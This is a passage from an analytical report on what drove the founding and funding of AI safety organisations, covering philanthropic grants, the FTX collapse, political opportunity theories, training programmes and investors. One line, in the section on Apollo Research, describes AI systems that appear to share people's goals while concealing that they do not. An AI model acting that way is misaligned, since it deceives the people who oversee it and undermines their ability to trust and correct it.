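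Ramos's result is also open to doubt because the department's budget rose gradually over the half-century, so it would correlate with anything else that grew during that period. Analysing year-to-year changes removes much of that problem, but none of his founding models based on changes reached overall statistical significance. Ramos concluded that political opportunities work slowly, through institutions, and seldom trigger an immediate response. But the same pattern would appear if the budget and the number of foundings had grown for unrelated reasons.

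*Signals or Mixed Signals* (Cornwall, King and colleagues, 2007), a study of the campaign for women's suffrage in the United States, supports explaining organisations and policy separately. It estimated how likely a state was to have a suffrage organisation in a given legislative year and, where an organisation existed and a suffrage bill had been introduced, how likely the bill was to pass one house of the legislature. The study found that campaigners and legislators responded differently to the same conditions. Campaigners organised when they thought change was possible. Legislators were more cautious and had their own careers to consider. They supported reform when they thought the campaigners were politically powerful, or when wider social and cultural change suggested a demand for it.

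This is one reason why an opening for mobilisation need not be an opening for reform. A founder can act on a hopeful guess, and if it is wrong, the founder and a few backers bear most of the loss, whereas a legislator who supports an unpopular bill may lose an election. The suffrage study tests the general idea more than the outcomes of interest in AI safety, because it measures whether a bill passed one house rather than whether a law or budget was adopted, and whether an organisation existed rather than whether foundings rose.

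### The objection to political opportunity

All these studies rely on the concept of political opportunity. Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, argue that the concept fails whether one defines it broadly or narrowly. If it means anything that gives people a chance to act together, then movements need political opportunities by definition, because a movement consists of people acting together. Under a narrower definition, the claim that movements need them could be false. One list they discuss has four items: how open the political system is, how stable its elite alliances are, whether a movement has elite allies, and how able and willing the state is to use repression. But researchers who tried to explain actual movements kept adding to the list. One study of the American campaign against US policy in Central America even counted President Reagan's preoccupation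 with the region as an opportunity, although the campaigners were protesting against his policies.

They also argue that the same opening can help one movement and hurt another, and that movements often grow when opportunities shrink. For example, the gay rights movement took off after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, months after Richard Nixon's inauguration ended a long period in which liberal Democrats dominated presidential politics.

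In *Paradigm Warriors*, Tarrow (1999) replied that Goodwin and Jasper had attacked a caricature. They had quoted his sentence about people joining movements in response to political opportunities, but a few pages earlier in the same book he had also mentioned familiar forms of protest, social networks and shared beliefs. In *Wise Quacks*, Tilly (1999) conceded that explanations in the field were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, but denied that its leading researchers were unaware of this. He thought Goodwin and Jasper's remedies would make explanation harder.

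Tarrow is right that few serious researchers explain movements by political opportunity alone, but his reply does not settle what counts as an opportunity. He himself warns against treating any political change as an opportunity in hindsight.

Meyer and Minkoff avoid part of this problem by using a definite list of measurable variables. But the idea of a policy window can bring it back. If a rise in foundings after presidential attention would have confirmed that attention is an opportunity, and a fall is taken to show that activists were exploiting a window, then no result could have counted against the theory. A fair test has to state the expected direction and timing in advance.

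Goodwin and Jasper add that researchers have mostly tested these theories on excluded groups seeking rights from the state. People who work on AI safety generally have full political rights, and many technical groups only want the government to let them do their research. Political openings should therefore matter less to technical groups than to policy and advocacy groups.

### Money and crowding as rival explanations

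Resource mobilisation is the theory that movements grow when they can obtain money, time and skilled people. Its best-known statement is McCarthy and Zald's *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). According to AcaWiki's *Resource mobilization and social movements*, earlier work had explained why movements succeeded or failed largely by how many people were angry about a problem. McCarthy and Zald doubted that this explanation was enough, because nearly every society has plenty of discontent but only some of it produces organisations.

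The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* distinguishes two versions of resource mobilisation theory, one in which wealthy or powerful outsiders provide the money and leadership, and one in which ordinary supporters provide the resources. AI safety, with its few large donors, is much closer to the first. Ramos's results support both resource mobilisation and structural change, because government grants are both a resource and a political decision. Separating the two theories requires cases in which private money changed but politics did not, or the reverse.

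Density dependence is the theory that the rate at which organisations are founded depends on how many similar ones already exist, a number sociologists call density. When there are very few, a new organisation is hard to explain to donors, recruits and officials. Each new one makes the type more familiar and the next one easier to found. Beyond some point, competition for the same money and people outweighs this benefit, and foundings slow.

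A common model of this sets the expected number of foundings a year equal to *e* to the power (*a* + *bN* − *cN*²), where *N* is the number of existing organisations and *b* and *c* are positive. Foundings then peak when *N* equals *b* divided by 2*c*. With the invented values *b* = 0.04 and *c* = 0.0002, foundings peak at 100 organisations, when they are about 7.4 times as frequent as when there were none. By 200 organisations, they have fallen back to the original rate.

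Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, found a curved relationship of this kind among American national labour unions from 1836 to 1985, both for the number of existing unions and for the number of recent foundings. They also found that as industrial unions, which organise everyone in an industry, became more numerous, fewer people founded craft unions, which organise a single trade. The number of craft unions had no such effect on the founding of industrial unions. A total for the whole AI safety field could therefore hide crowding in one part of it. For example, policy groups might compete for the same few grants while technical groups still had room to grow.

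*Organizational Form Emergence* (2014), which pools results from many studies, found that density had a positive early effect on average, but that the effect varied widely. Types of organisation with simple goals and tangible products gained more acceptance. Most AI safety organisations produce research or advice, and their goals take some explaining, so they may have benefited less than average.

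### What each theory predicts for AI safety

None of these studies measured private donors' budgets, so the predictions about philanthropy apply each theory beyond the evidence for it. The threat theory in the table is based on the cases in which movements grew as their political prospects worsened.

| Theory | New organisations | Budgets | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | More foundings within about a year of heavy media coverage or the arrival of a friendlier government, even if laws and budgets stay the same | Donors may give more to policy work; attention alone does not raise government budgets | No rise after prominent letters, hearings or summits |
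| Structural change | More foundings in countries that create agencies, laws or grants than in countries that do not | Government budgets rise after a new law or a change of government | Similar growth in countries with and without such changes |
| Policy window | Existing groups expand and lobby while leaders are interested; foundings stay flat or fall until later | Donors favour groups that can act immediately | An immediate surge of new policy groups when a national leader takes up the issue |
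| Threat | More foundings when governments become hostile or withdraw protections | Donors give more as public support falls | Fewer foundings after a hostile change |
| Resource mobilisation | Foundings follow the supply of money and skilled people, with or without political attention | Philanthropic budgets rise before foundings do | A sustained rise in foundings while resources shrink |
| Density dependence | Foundings accelerate while organisations are few, then slow as they become numerous, even if money and attention stay the same | No direct prediction | Continued acceleration in parts of the field that are already crowded |

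The predictions of the signal and resource mobilisation theories differ most clearly when AI safety is prominent in the news but grants are shrinking, or when grants are growing but few people in politics are paying attention. The signal and policy window theories make different predictions for the first year after a president or prime minister takes up the issue. Density dependence is the hardest to test this early, because a slowdown caused by crowding would look much the same as one caused by a shortage of money.

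## How much of the growth does private money explain?

Resource mobilisation theory predicts that organisations multiply when donors give more and stop multiplying when donors give less. The history of AI safety supports the first half better than the second. Private donors started some well-known organisations and kept many others going. But the founding rate did not fall for long after a large donor collapsed in 2022. It reached its highest full-year level in 2024, a year before the biggest donor more than doubled its giving.

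### From a donor's decision to an organisation

Private money contributes to growth most directly through a seed grant for an organisation that does not exist yet. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019) announced the grant on 28 February. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University*, which sets out the case for the grant, puts great weight on the centre's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. It says the foundation would reconsider its support if he left. Helen Toner, another member of the founding team, came from Open Philanthropy's staff.

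Renewed grants kept the centre growing. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records another $38.9 million over three years that August. Together with the earlier grant, these come to about $102 million. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant from the centre's second donor, Hewlett itself, within a year of the launch. It was $2 million, about a fiftieth of what Open Philanthropy gave. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff when the university signed an enlarged agreement with the centre's main funder.

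Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, started smaller. It opened in June 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave it four grants totalling $9.42 million that year. (The website of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists two grants totalling $8.79 million, probably because the page predates the others.) Open Philanthropy renewed its support in August 2022 with $10.7 million for 18 months, and gave $5.3 million in 2023. Much larger sums came later: $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), and more than $70 million over two years in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

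Redwood's 2022 grant was worth about $7 million a year and its 2026 grant about $35 million. A count of foundings doesn't show this increase, because Redwood appears in it only once, in 2021. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes a tension between expanding existing grantees and creating new ones, since both take up the time of the same few grantmakers. A bigger budget can therefore make existing organisations larger without adding new ones.

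Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible for Redwood, because few donors in 2021 could have provided that much. It is less clear for other groups. Campos and Schiff describe a dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, in which defenders argued that OpenAI would have raised the money from someone else. The same could be true of safety start-ups with a product to sell. Such companies have raised about $268 million from investors, who expect a return.

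Some organisations began with much less. MATS, the training programme, was a side project of students connected with Stanford when it received its first $250,000 in 2019. According to Coefficient Giving, the programme's first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Open Philanthropy later granted $709,567 for the programme to AI Safety Support, a separate organisation. In this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an established body receives and manages money for a project that has no legal entity of its own, so the founders can start work before they have set up a charity.

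Regranting makes it easier still. A donor gives a budget to several people, who each choose recipients without the donor's approval. Manifund works this way and can complete a grant in days. Its 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, while Coefficient's averaged about $1.8 million. The smaller sum will pay someone to try an idea for a few months, but not to run an organisation for a year.

Donors can also publish a call for proposals, which lists the work they want and invites applications. Coefficient's 2025 call for technical research helped raise its spending on that subject from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient later closed the call. Its staff explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they had not received good applications for many of the gaps they considered critical, so they were looking for people to fill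 them instead.

Coefficient Giving now decides that an organisation should exist and looks for someone to lead it, rather than choosing among founders who answer a call for proposals. In 2026 it approved $160 million to start Resolution, an alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The second approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The foundation also launched Project Tailwind to find more founders, and particularly hopes to attract people who now work at AI companies.

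*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reaches a similar view of these donors from interviews and documents. Many of the field's donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The paper finds that people in the movement try to reshape whole fields of expertise rather than just support the experts already there. Donors who work this way are partly responsible for the founding of new organisations.

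### Why donors raised or cut their budgets

By Campos and Schiff's figures, Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023, so its reasons matter more than any other donor's. In its 2019 case for CSET, the foundation predicted that demands for government action would become more frequent if AI kept improving, and it wanted officials to have good advice by then. It also worried that the new centre might draw attention to AI and lead to regulation too early.

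The clearest cut in funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable foundation collapsed. Open Philanthropy then paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who led its work on AI risk, explained the pause within days in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), giving financial rather than political reasons. He wrote that FTX's failure would leave many more projects looking for money and that the number of people seeking grants was growing. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy's capital had shrunk, partly because of a fall in the shares of Meta, the company Dustin Moskovitz co-founded as Facebook.

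The pause lasted about two months. To set a new standard, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its grants of the previous 18 months in these areas, together with some from FTX's funds. It then calculated how long its capital would last at different rates of spending. With a real return of 5 per cent, spending 8 per cent of the starting capital each year exhausts it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5 per cent in about 50. The foundation chose a level of spending that it could double before reaching the 20-year path. About 55 per cent of the money it had recently granted would have met the new standard. A budget set this way rises and falls with the donor's investments, regardless of politics.

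The best candidate for a political effect is the increase in policy grants after the release of ChatGPT, which Campos and Schiff link to new public and official attention. In the 2026 dataset of events in the field, governance grants rise from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, so they had nearly tripled before ChatGPT could have had any effect. However, the 2021 figure must leave out the $47 million that Open Philanthropy granted to CSET that year. Adding it would make the 2021 total larger than that of 2022 or 2023, though some of the money was for 2022 and later.

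Coefficient's reasons for the recent increases are mostly about AI itself. In its March 2026 letter about 2025, it explains that more capable models had made experimental safety research more tractable, which left money and talent as the main constraints. Berger admits that he had repeatedly expected AI progress to slow down and been wrong. Total commitments for technical safety, security and field-building, a wider category than technical research alone, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In the later update, it explains that it is still increasing its funding because powerful AI may arrive sooner than many experts had thought, and because new donors may soon enter the field and will need organisations ready to use their money.

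Neither statement cites a law, a summit or a new agency as a reason to give more to AI safety. This is some evidence that such events did not drive the increase, because the March letter does cite a political event, cuts in government development aid, as having created more good opportunities for the foundation's giving as a whole. The evidence is not conclusive, because the statements also serve to attract staff and donors, and a foundation that wants to work with both American parties has reason to keep politics out of public documents. Politics may also affect where the money goes more than how much there is. Coefficient recently hired a new head for its AI policy work in Washington.

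Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are far more political. According to Manifund's summary, he wants certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, and off-switches, as well as constructive projects such as AI tools that assist human intelligence. A government would have to impose most of the restrictions. These priorities explain which applicants the fund prefers, but not why its giving fell from about $42 million in 2023 to about $35 million in 2025.

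The Future of Life Institute's budget comes mainly from individual gifts. Campos and Schiff record $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015, the year of the institute's first open letter on AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, later made a very large donation. Because the institute depends on so few gifts, its spending is weak evidence of how donors in general respond to events.

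Public funding has not visibly displaced private money, at least for the largest donor. Taillandier and colleagues explain that effective altruist organisations typically rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. AI safety became less neglected as states began to pay for it, which should have made it less attractive to these organisations. Coefficient instead doubled its giving in 2025. Berger explained to Smith that government institutes had struggled to keep their staff, and that philanthropy could build up expertise before governments were ready to regulate.

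### The FTX Future Fund as a natural experiment

The FTX Future Fund is the closest example of funding changing suddenly for reasons unrelated to AI. It opened in February 2022, and by August it had made $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety, or about $32 million by a broader estimate. It shut down in November, and some recipients had to pay money back.

The number of AI safety organisations founded outside government rose in 2022, dipped in 2023 by no more than chance could produce, and reached a record in 2024. If the supply of money set the founding rate, the number should have risen in 2022 and then dropped.

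It is harder to establish which organisations the fund started. At least one large grant, $6.6 million to Redwood in July 2022, went to a group that already existed. That grant was about a third of the named total. Closures are also hard to establish. McAleese's technical table lists none for 2022 or 2023, but it tends to omit short-lived groups, so the fund's collapse probably ended more work than the table shows.

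Several things could have kept the founding rate up. The fund was open for only nine months, so few people can have planned around it for long. Open Philanthropy invited grantees affected by the collapse to apply for funding, but didn't guarantee them money (*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by…*). Karnofsky expected total spending on these areas to stay flat or rise despite the higher standard, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. Some organisations that opened in 2023 may have raised their money before the crash.

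FTX's collapse is also a flawed test of the effect of funding because it came in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a surge of interest in AI. Without that surge, foundings might have fallen sharply in 2023. The case still counts against the simplest version of the money explanation, in which each year's foundings follow that year's grants. It does not show that founders can do without donors, since other donors remained and replaced part of the lost funding.

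Open Philanthropy's budget supports the same conclusion. The funder spent less on technical safety in 2024 than in 2021, but founders set up more technical organisations. Its technical grants more than tripled in 2025 without any visible jump in foundings, but the count for that year is incomplete, and new money may take a year or more to produce new organisations. If there is such a delay, the numbers of foundings in 2026 and 2027 should be exceptionally high. If they are not, the constraint was probably a shortage of founders.

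### The Center for AI Policy and the preference for research

Donors also influence which kinds of organisation survive. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong laws against catastrophic AI risks, including a licensing system for the most advanced models. In two years its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional staffers, and three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

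A former employee blamed the closure partly on donors. By this account, AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and direct advocacy received less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding. The funding figure is uncertain. Public grant lists suggested less than 2 per cent, but after allowing for unpublished grants, the former employee was 90 per cent confident only that the share was between 1 and 15 per cent. The figure also covers a narrow kind of work, mainly lobbying by organisations classed as 501(c)(4) under US tax law.

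Tax law explains some of the gap. Gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations are not tax-deductible, and many foundations and workplace giving schemes cannot make them. The former employee estimated that this makes about 38 per cent of American giving unavailable to these organisations. A donor with no objection to lobbying might still find research easier to fund.

According to the former employee, donors also worried that a weak advocacy group could use up the limited time legislators have for AI safety, and that clumsy lobbying could lock in a bad law or make AI safety a partisan cause. Open Philanthropy had expressed a related fear when it funded CSET in 2019, so donors did not invent the concern just to reject one applicant. People familiar with the funding decisions also pointed to the centre's mistakes. It had hired too quickly, and two of its founding team left early after disagreements over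 its direction.

The former employee set out to show that donors opposed advocacy, but later withdrew that charge as too strong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the centre more than once, and Open Philanthropy had supported another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The remaining complaint, that the standard for advocacy is too high, is hard to judge without seeing the rejected applications. The closure does show that political access was not enough to keep the centre open. Its staff met congressional offices about four times a week, on average, during a period of intense interest in AI, but could not replace the missing grants.

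### New money from AI companies

Much of the money people now discuss has not reached any organisation. For private donors, it helps to separate forecasts and pledges from commitments (grants a donor has approved) and payments.

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in August 2026 | $352 million | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected total for the year |
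| Longview Philanthropy in 2026 | About $350 million | Manifund's estimate, from doubling a half-year figure |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants | $130 million | Announced |
| Campaign for one congressional candidate in New York | $19 million | Spent |
| New charitable assets from Anthropic and OpenAI shares | $370 billion | Forecast, for all causes |

Even commitments can overstate a year's spending, because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three. Forecasts can also be too low. In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI spending might not rise dramatically that year, but within six months the foundation was on course to almost triple it.

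The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, but this is a guess based on the $130 million already announced and the foundation's plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The foundation counts biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as "AI resilience", so only part of the money will go to AI safety organisations.

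The largest figure is also the most speculative. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the expected stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith and Berger calculate that if the owners gave away 10 per cent a year, all causes together would receive around $40 billion annually. That amount depends on the listings, the share prices and the later choices of many individuals. Another estimate puts the intended donations of Anthropic's founders, staff and sympathetic investors at $100–200 billion, but the founders' pledges are not legally binding.

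This money may already have influenced budgets, although hardly anyone has received it. Coefficient gives the expected wave of donors as a reason to expand organisations now, since hiring and planning take time. The expectation of gifts could therefore contribute to a rise in foundings in 2026, before the gifts arrive.

Political spending has moved faster than charitable giving. In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a campaign network called Public First supported Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety legislation, and a rival network, Leading the Future, opposed him. Leicht's *The Flood* puts the money behind Bores, who lost, at $19 million. Leicht argues that such fights scare politicians away from AI altogether, and that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to use the money that AI company staff may soon offer. This is one commentator's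 opinion, but Coefficient likewise reports that staff and suitable founders are now scarcer than money for its own grants.

### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient provided about 72 per cent of the money that the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, its share will fall to a little over half. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. New funds do not always bring new donors. Lightcone Commons, which opened to applicants in 2026, gets its first money from Moskovitz and Tallinn, among others.

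Campos and Schiff see two dangers in concentrated funding. First, a movement with few donors is exposed to its donors' risks, as the FTX affair showed. Second, donors with close ties to the AI industry may have a conflict of interest that makes them reluctant to fund work the industry's leaders would find hostile. A broader base of small donors would reduce both dangers, but the field has never had such a base.

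Gifts from AI company staff would bring in more donors without removing either danger. The new donors' wealth would depend on the same few share prices, and a strict law that lowered the value of those companies would also leave less money for the groups that campaigned for it. It would also become harder to tell how much of the field's growth came from private money and how much from AI progress, because more capable models would both alarm donors and make them richer.

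## How much do AI progress, incidents and trained people explain?

More capable AI models can lead people to start organisations even if no donor gets richer and no politician takes an interest, because the models give researchers something new to study and make the risks look closer. People in the field can react as soon as they get access to a model, while the public usually reacts later, once a company turns the model into a popular product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022.

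### Language models before and after ChatGPT

Much early safety work was philosophical or mathematical, because nobody had yet built the systems it was about. In the 2026 dataset of events in the field's history, such work accounts for 67 per cent of events from 2005 to 2013 (though there are only nine) and 6 per cent from 2024 to mid-2026. Technical safety research accounts for about 60 per cent of events in the later period.

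Large language models, which learn to write from huge collections of text, made much of that research possible. Interpretability researchers could look inside a system that wrote essays and code, and evaluators could test whether it would deceive its users. Some of the newest groups study things that older models didn't do. Geodesic, for example, works on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

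Interpretability research began to grow before ChatGPT. The number of preprints found by a fairly strict keyword search doubled from 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021. It reached 81 in 2022, then grew faster each year, to 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. ChatGPT, or the money and attention that followed it, may explain this later acceleration.

The founding dates of technical organisations fit even less well with ChatGPT as a cause. Foundings had already risen sharply in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was released only about a month before the end of 2022. In 2023, the first full year after the release, the number fell. FTX's collapse may have hidden an increase that year, but it can't explain the rise in the two years before.

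The growth of policy and advocacy groups fits the timing of ChatGPT's release better, because most of it came after 2022. These groups depend more on an audience than on access to models, and few officials or journalists were interested in AI safety before ChatGPT.

### Founders' own accounts

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was working on AI risk long before ChatGPT. According to the introduction to her 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, she became involved in effective altruism around 2014. She later came to think that AI might matter a great deal, studied computer science, and worked on safety at DeepMind and OpenAI. Her METR profile, *Beth Barnes*, lists work at DeepMind on scaling laws, which researchers use to forecast how models will improve with more data and computing power. At OpenAI she checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release.

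The team that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano started in 2022 became METR only in December 2023, according to an interview transcript from thetranscriptdesk, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. A count that dates METR to 2023 therefore makes it look like a response to ChatGPT. Barnes's career suggests that AI progress did matter, but as a trend she had studied for years. In another interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), she said METR's basic mission was to make sure that dangerous AI does not take the world by surprise.

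It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT prompted the founding of Apollo Research, which its founders announced in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. The announcement (Apollo Research, 2023) does not mention ChatGPT. The founders wrote that AI systems might appear to share people's goals while concealing that they don't, and that detecting this in real models was the most tractable step towards preventing several kinds of catastrophe. Their plan required models worth testing and companies willing to give outsiders access to them. They hoped to audit the leading companies' models and advise lawmakers on auditing rules, so they evidently expected some political interest too.

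Money came at about the same time. Apollo already had starter funding and the charity Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor, and it was looking for another $4–6 million. The next month it received $1.5 million, which Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) describes as a grant for start-up costs. (The 2026 dataset shows no grants for evaluations before 2024, so it must have misdated, misclassified or missed this one.)

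Ryan Kidd of MATS, who is outside both organisations, credits the incubator Halcyon Futures with helping to launch Goodfire and Transluce, both founded in 2024. An incubator can supply money, advice and introductions, but founders still need a subject to work on, and both groups study the inner workings of modern models.

Founding statements are weak evidence about motives. Founders want donations and staff, so few would write that they started an organisation because the topic had become fashionable. The statements are better evidence of what the founders needed. METR and Apollo both needed capable models, people who already knew how to study them, and an early backer.

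### From trainee to founder

Soon after Apollo opened, one of its founders argued publicly that there should be more AI safety organisations, mainly because good people could not find work in the field. The founder thought the applicants from Apollo's first hiring round alone were probably enough to start a handful of new groups. The founder said existing organisations were growing too slowly to hire everyone capable, and independent research did not suit most people, especially those with families. The founder guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as jobs, depending on how much training an employer would accept.

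The founder who made this estimate was an interested party and admitted having no solid method for it. The proposed remedy was a starter package of $100,000–300,000 per person for a team of up to five, to cover about a year's work. A team of five would receive at most $1.5 million, roughly what Apollo itself had received.

The founder also argued that few people had founded anything because donors were waiting for good proposals, while potential founders, seeing that funding had become scarcer after FTX collapsed, were holding back. Some people objected that the real shortage was of research ideas or experienced mentors. The founder replied that people develop ideas and gain experience by running projects, so waiting for both first would keep the field small.

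If this is right, a surplus of trained people should lead to new organisations once somebody makes them easier to start. MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months, is the best-documented case of such training. MATS reported before its summer 2026 programme that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo, Timaeus and Simplex.

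Ten per cent of the 446 fellows MATS had then trained is about 45 people. If two alumni founded each organisation together, they would have started about 22. McAleese's tables list 60 organisations founded outside government from 2022 to September 2025. So MATS alumni probably helped found a sizeable minority of recent organisations, though some of their start-ups may not be in his tables.

The 10 per cent figure also covers different things in different statements. In an earlier MATS notice, it covers only people who finished before 2025 and start-ups that are still active. Kidd applies it to those who founded "orgs or teams", and starting a team inside an existing organisation is a much smaller step than starting a new organisation.

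MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. In each cohort with published results, between 83 and 100 per cent of respondents reported a job at an AI safety organisation. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. This bias could be large for the spring 2024 extension, in which 36 fellows continued their research for some months after the main programme. Only four of them appear in the survey results, and all four reported working at an AI safety organisation. When MATS followed up the whole cohort within five months of the programme, it found 61 per cent working full-time on AI safety, but only 6 per cent, about two people, at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, and 17 per cent had no job yet, though some of these may have found one by the time of the survey.

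That follow-up supports the claim that trained people outnumber jobs, but it doesn't show that MATS turned anyone into a founder, because MATS publishes no comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Rejected applicants would make a good comparison group, since Kidd has written that many are very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. For the summer 2026 programme, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. Mentors ranked the finalists and put the lower-ranked ones on a waiting list, so comparing the last people admitted with the first ones left on the list would test the programme's effect much better than any alumni survey.

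Alumni offer some evidence about how the programme helps. When asked what had made the difference, 32 survey respondents named better research skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional contacts. Contacts matter particularly to founders, who must find partners and persuade donors. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Kidd recalls that without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22 he would have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow.

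Shared offices also provide contacts, along with much of the administration. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues write in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that capable researchers are kept from starting groups by the work of finding a co-founder, making the first hires and setting up a legal body that can receive grants. LISA opened in September 2023. It offered desks, meeting rooms and help with immigration, and planned to act as a fiscal sponsor. Apollo worked there, as did Leap Labs, another group co-founded by a MATS alumnus. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, a Prospect journalist met Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, at a co-working space in Whitechapel that housed several other safety teams (*Can we make AI safe?*).

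Fox and colleagues also give British government interest as a reason to choose London, citing the summit and the AI Safety Institute. The government had already announced the summit and set up the taskforce that became the institute by the time LISA opened, so this interest may have been a reason from the start. Their other reasons, such as the AI companies' London offices and the researchers who couldn't move to California, did not depend on it.

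Incubators go further by helping people found organisations. Eleven organisations took part in Catalyze Impact's pilot programme in the winter of 2024–25, and some had received initial funding by the time Catalyze introduced them. Eleven is more than the seven foundings in McAleese's combined count for the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that his search misses very young groups. It is unclear how many of the eleven will last. In 2026 MATS added its own track for founders.

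Kidd thinks such help came late. He reports that mentor applications to MATS were growing by 50 per cent a year, and trainee applications faster, while the number of working researchers grew by only 25 per cent. He heads a training programme and acknowledges that this gives him a stake in the argument. One critic replied that young people urged to found something in AI safety would mostly end up selling training materials to the big AI companies. Kidd knew of about 150 organisations that he thought helped, and two companies from the field that sold such materials. The critic expected many more of these companies within a year or two.

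MATS training can't explain the first rise, because the programme began very small and did not open applications to everyone until summer 2022. The people who founded organisations in 2021 had mostly learned their trade elsewhere, some of them inside AI companies. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025.

Training is also hard to separate from money. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, and LISA received about $1.6 million in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. When someone leaves a donor-funded course, moves into a donor-funded office and starts a group on a donor's grant, it makes little sense to ask whether training or money was the real cause. Coefficient Giving paid to create Resolution, for example, which MATS lists among the organisations its researchers founded.

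### A community that recruits itself

A study of the AI safety field's epistemic culture, the shared practices by which a community produces and judges knowledge, treats training as one part of a larger cycle. Community-building brings in people who do research, and the research gives newcomers a reason to join and something to work on. The study describes four activities that sustain the community: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models out of concern about the risks, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted to the same forums.

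This convincingly describes how the field recruits, and it explains why growth could continue through the FTX collapse. Each new organisation can train more people who might start another, so growth compounds without any outside trigger. Density dependence predicts similar growth while organisations are few.

The study's explanation is weaker on timing. It dates the community to the early 2000s, and forums, reading groups and careers advice all existed well before 2020, so something must have sped up the cycle around 2021. More capable models are a good candidate, as are Open Philanthropy's technical grants, which peaked that year. The study also doesn't compare the community with others, so it can't show which of the four activities matter or whether a field without them would have grown as fast.

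### Investors and commercial demand

Some founders expect to have customers, so they don't need a donor or a training programme. The 2026 dataset lists five investments in companies classified there as safety start-ups, all from 2023 onwards. Protect AI raised $108.5 million, Goodfire and HiddenLayer $50 million each, Gray Swan $40 million and Lakera $20 million.

Whether this counts as AI safety money depends on the company. Goodfire is the only one of the five that specialises in interpretability. Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera mainly sell businesses protection against attacks on the AI systems they use, which is useful but hardly fits this report's definition of an AI safety organisation. Goodfire and Gray Swan, which McAleese does count, together raised $90 million, about a third of the total.

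More such companies are appearing. Kidd lists six venture-backed security start-ups that launched in 2025, including Theorem and Virtue AI. The case for expecting many more rests on an analogy with cybersecurity in Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* (November 2025). Cybersecurity is now a $300 billion industry because companies can't do business online unless their customers and partners trust them, and the article predicts that AI will need safeguards for the same reason.

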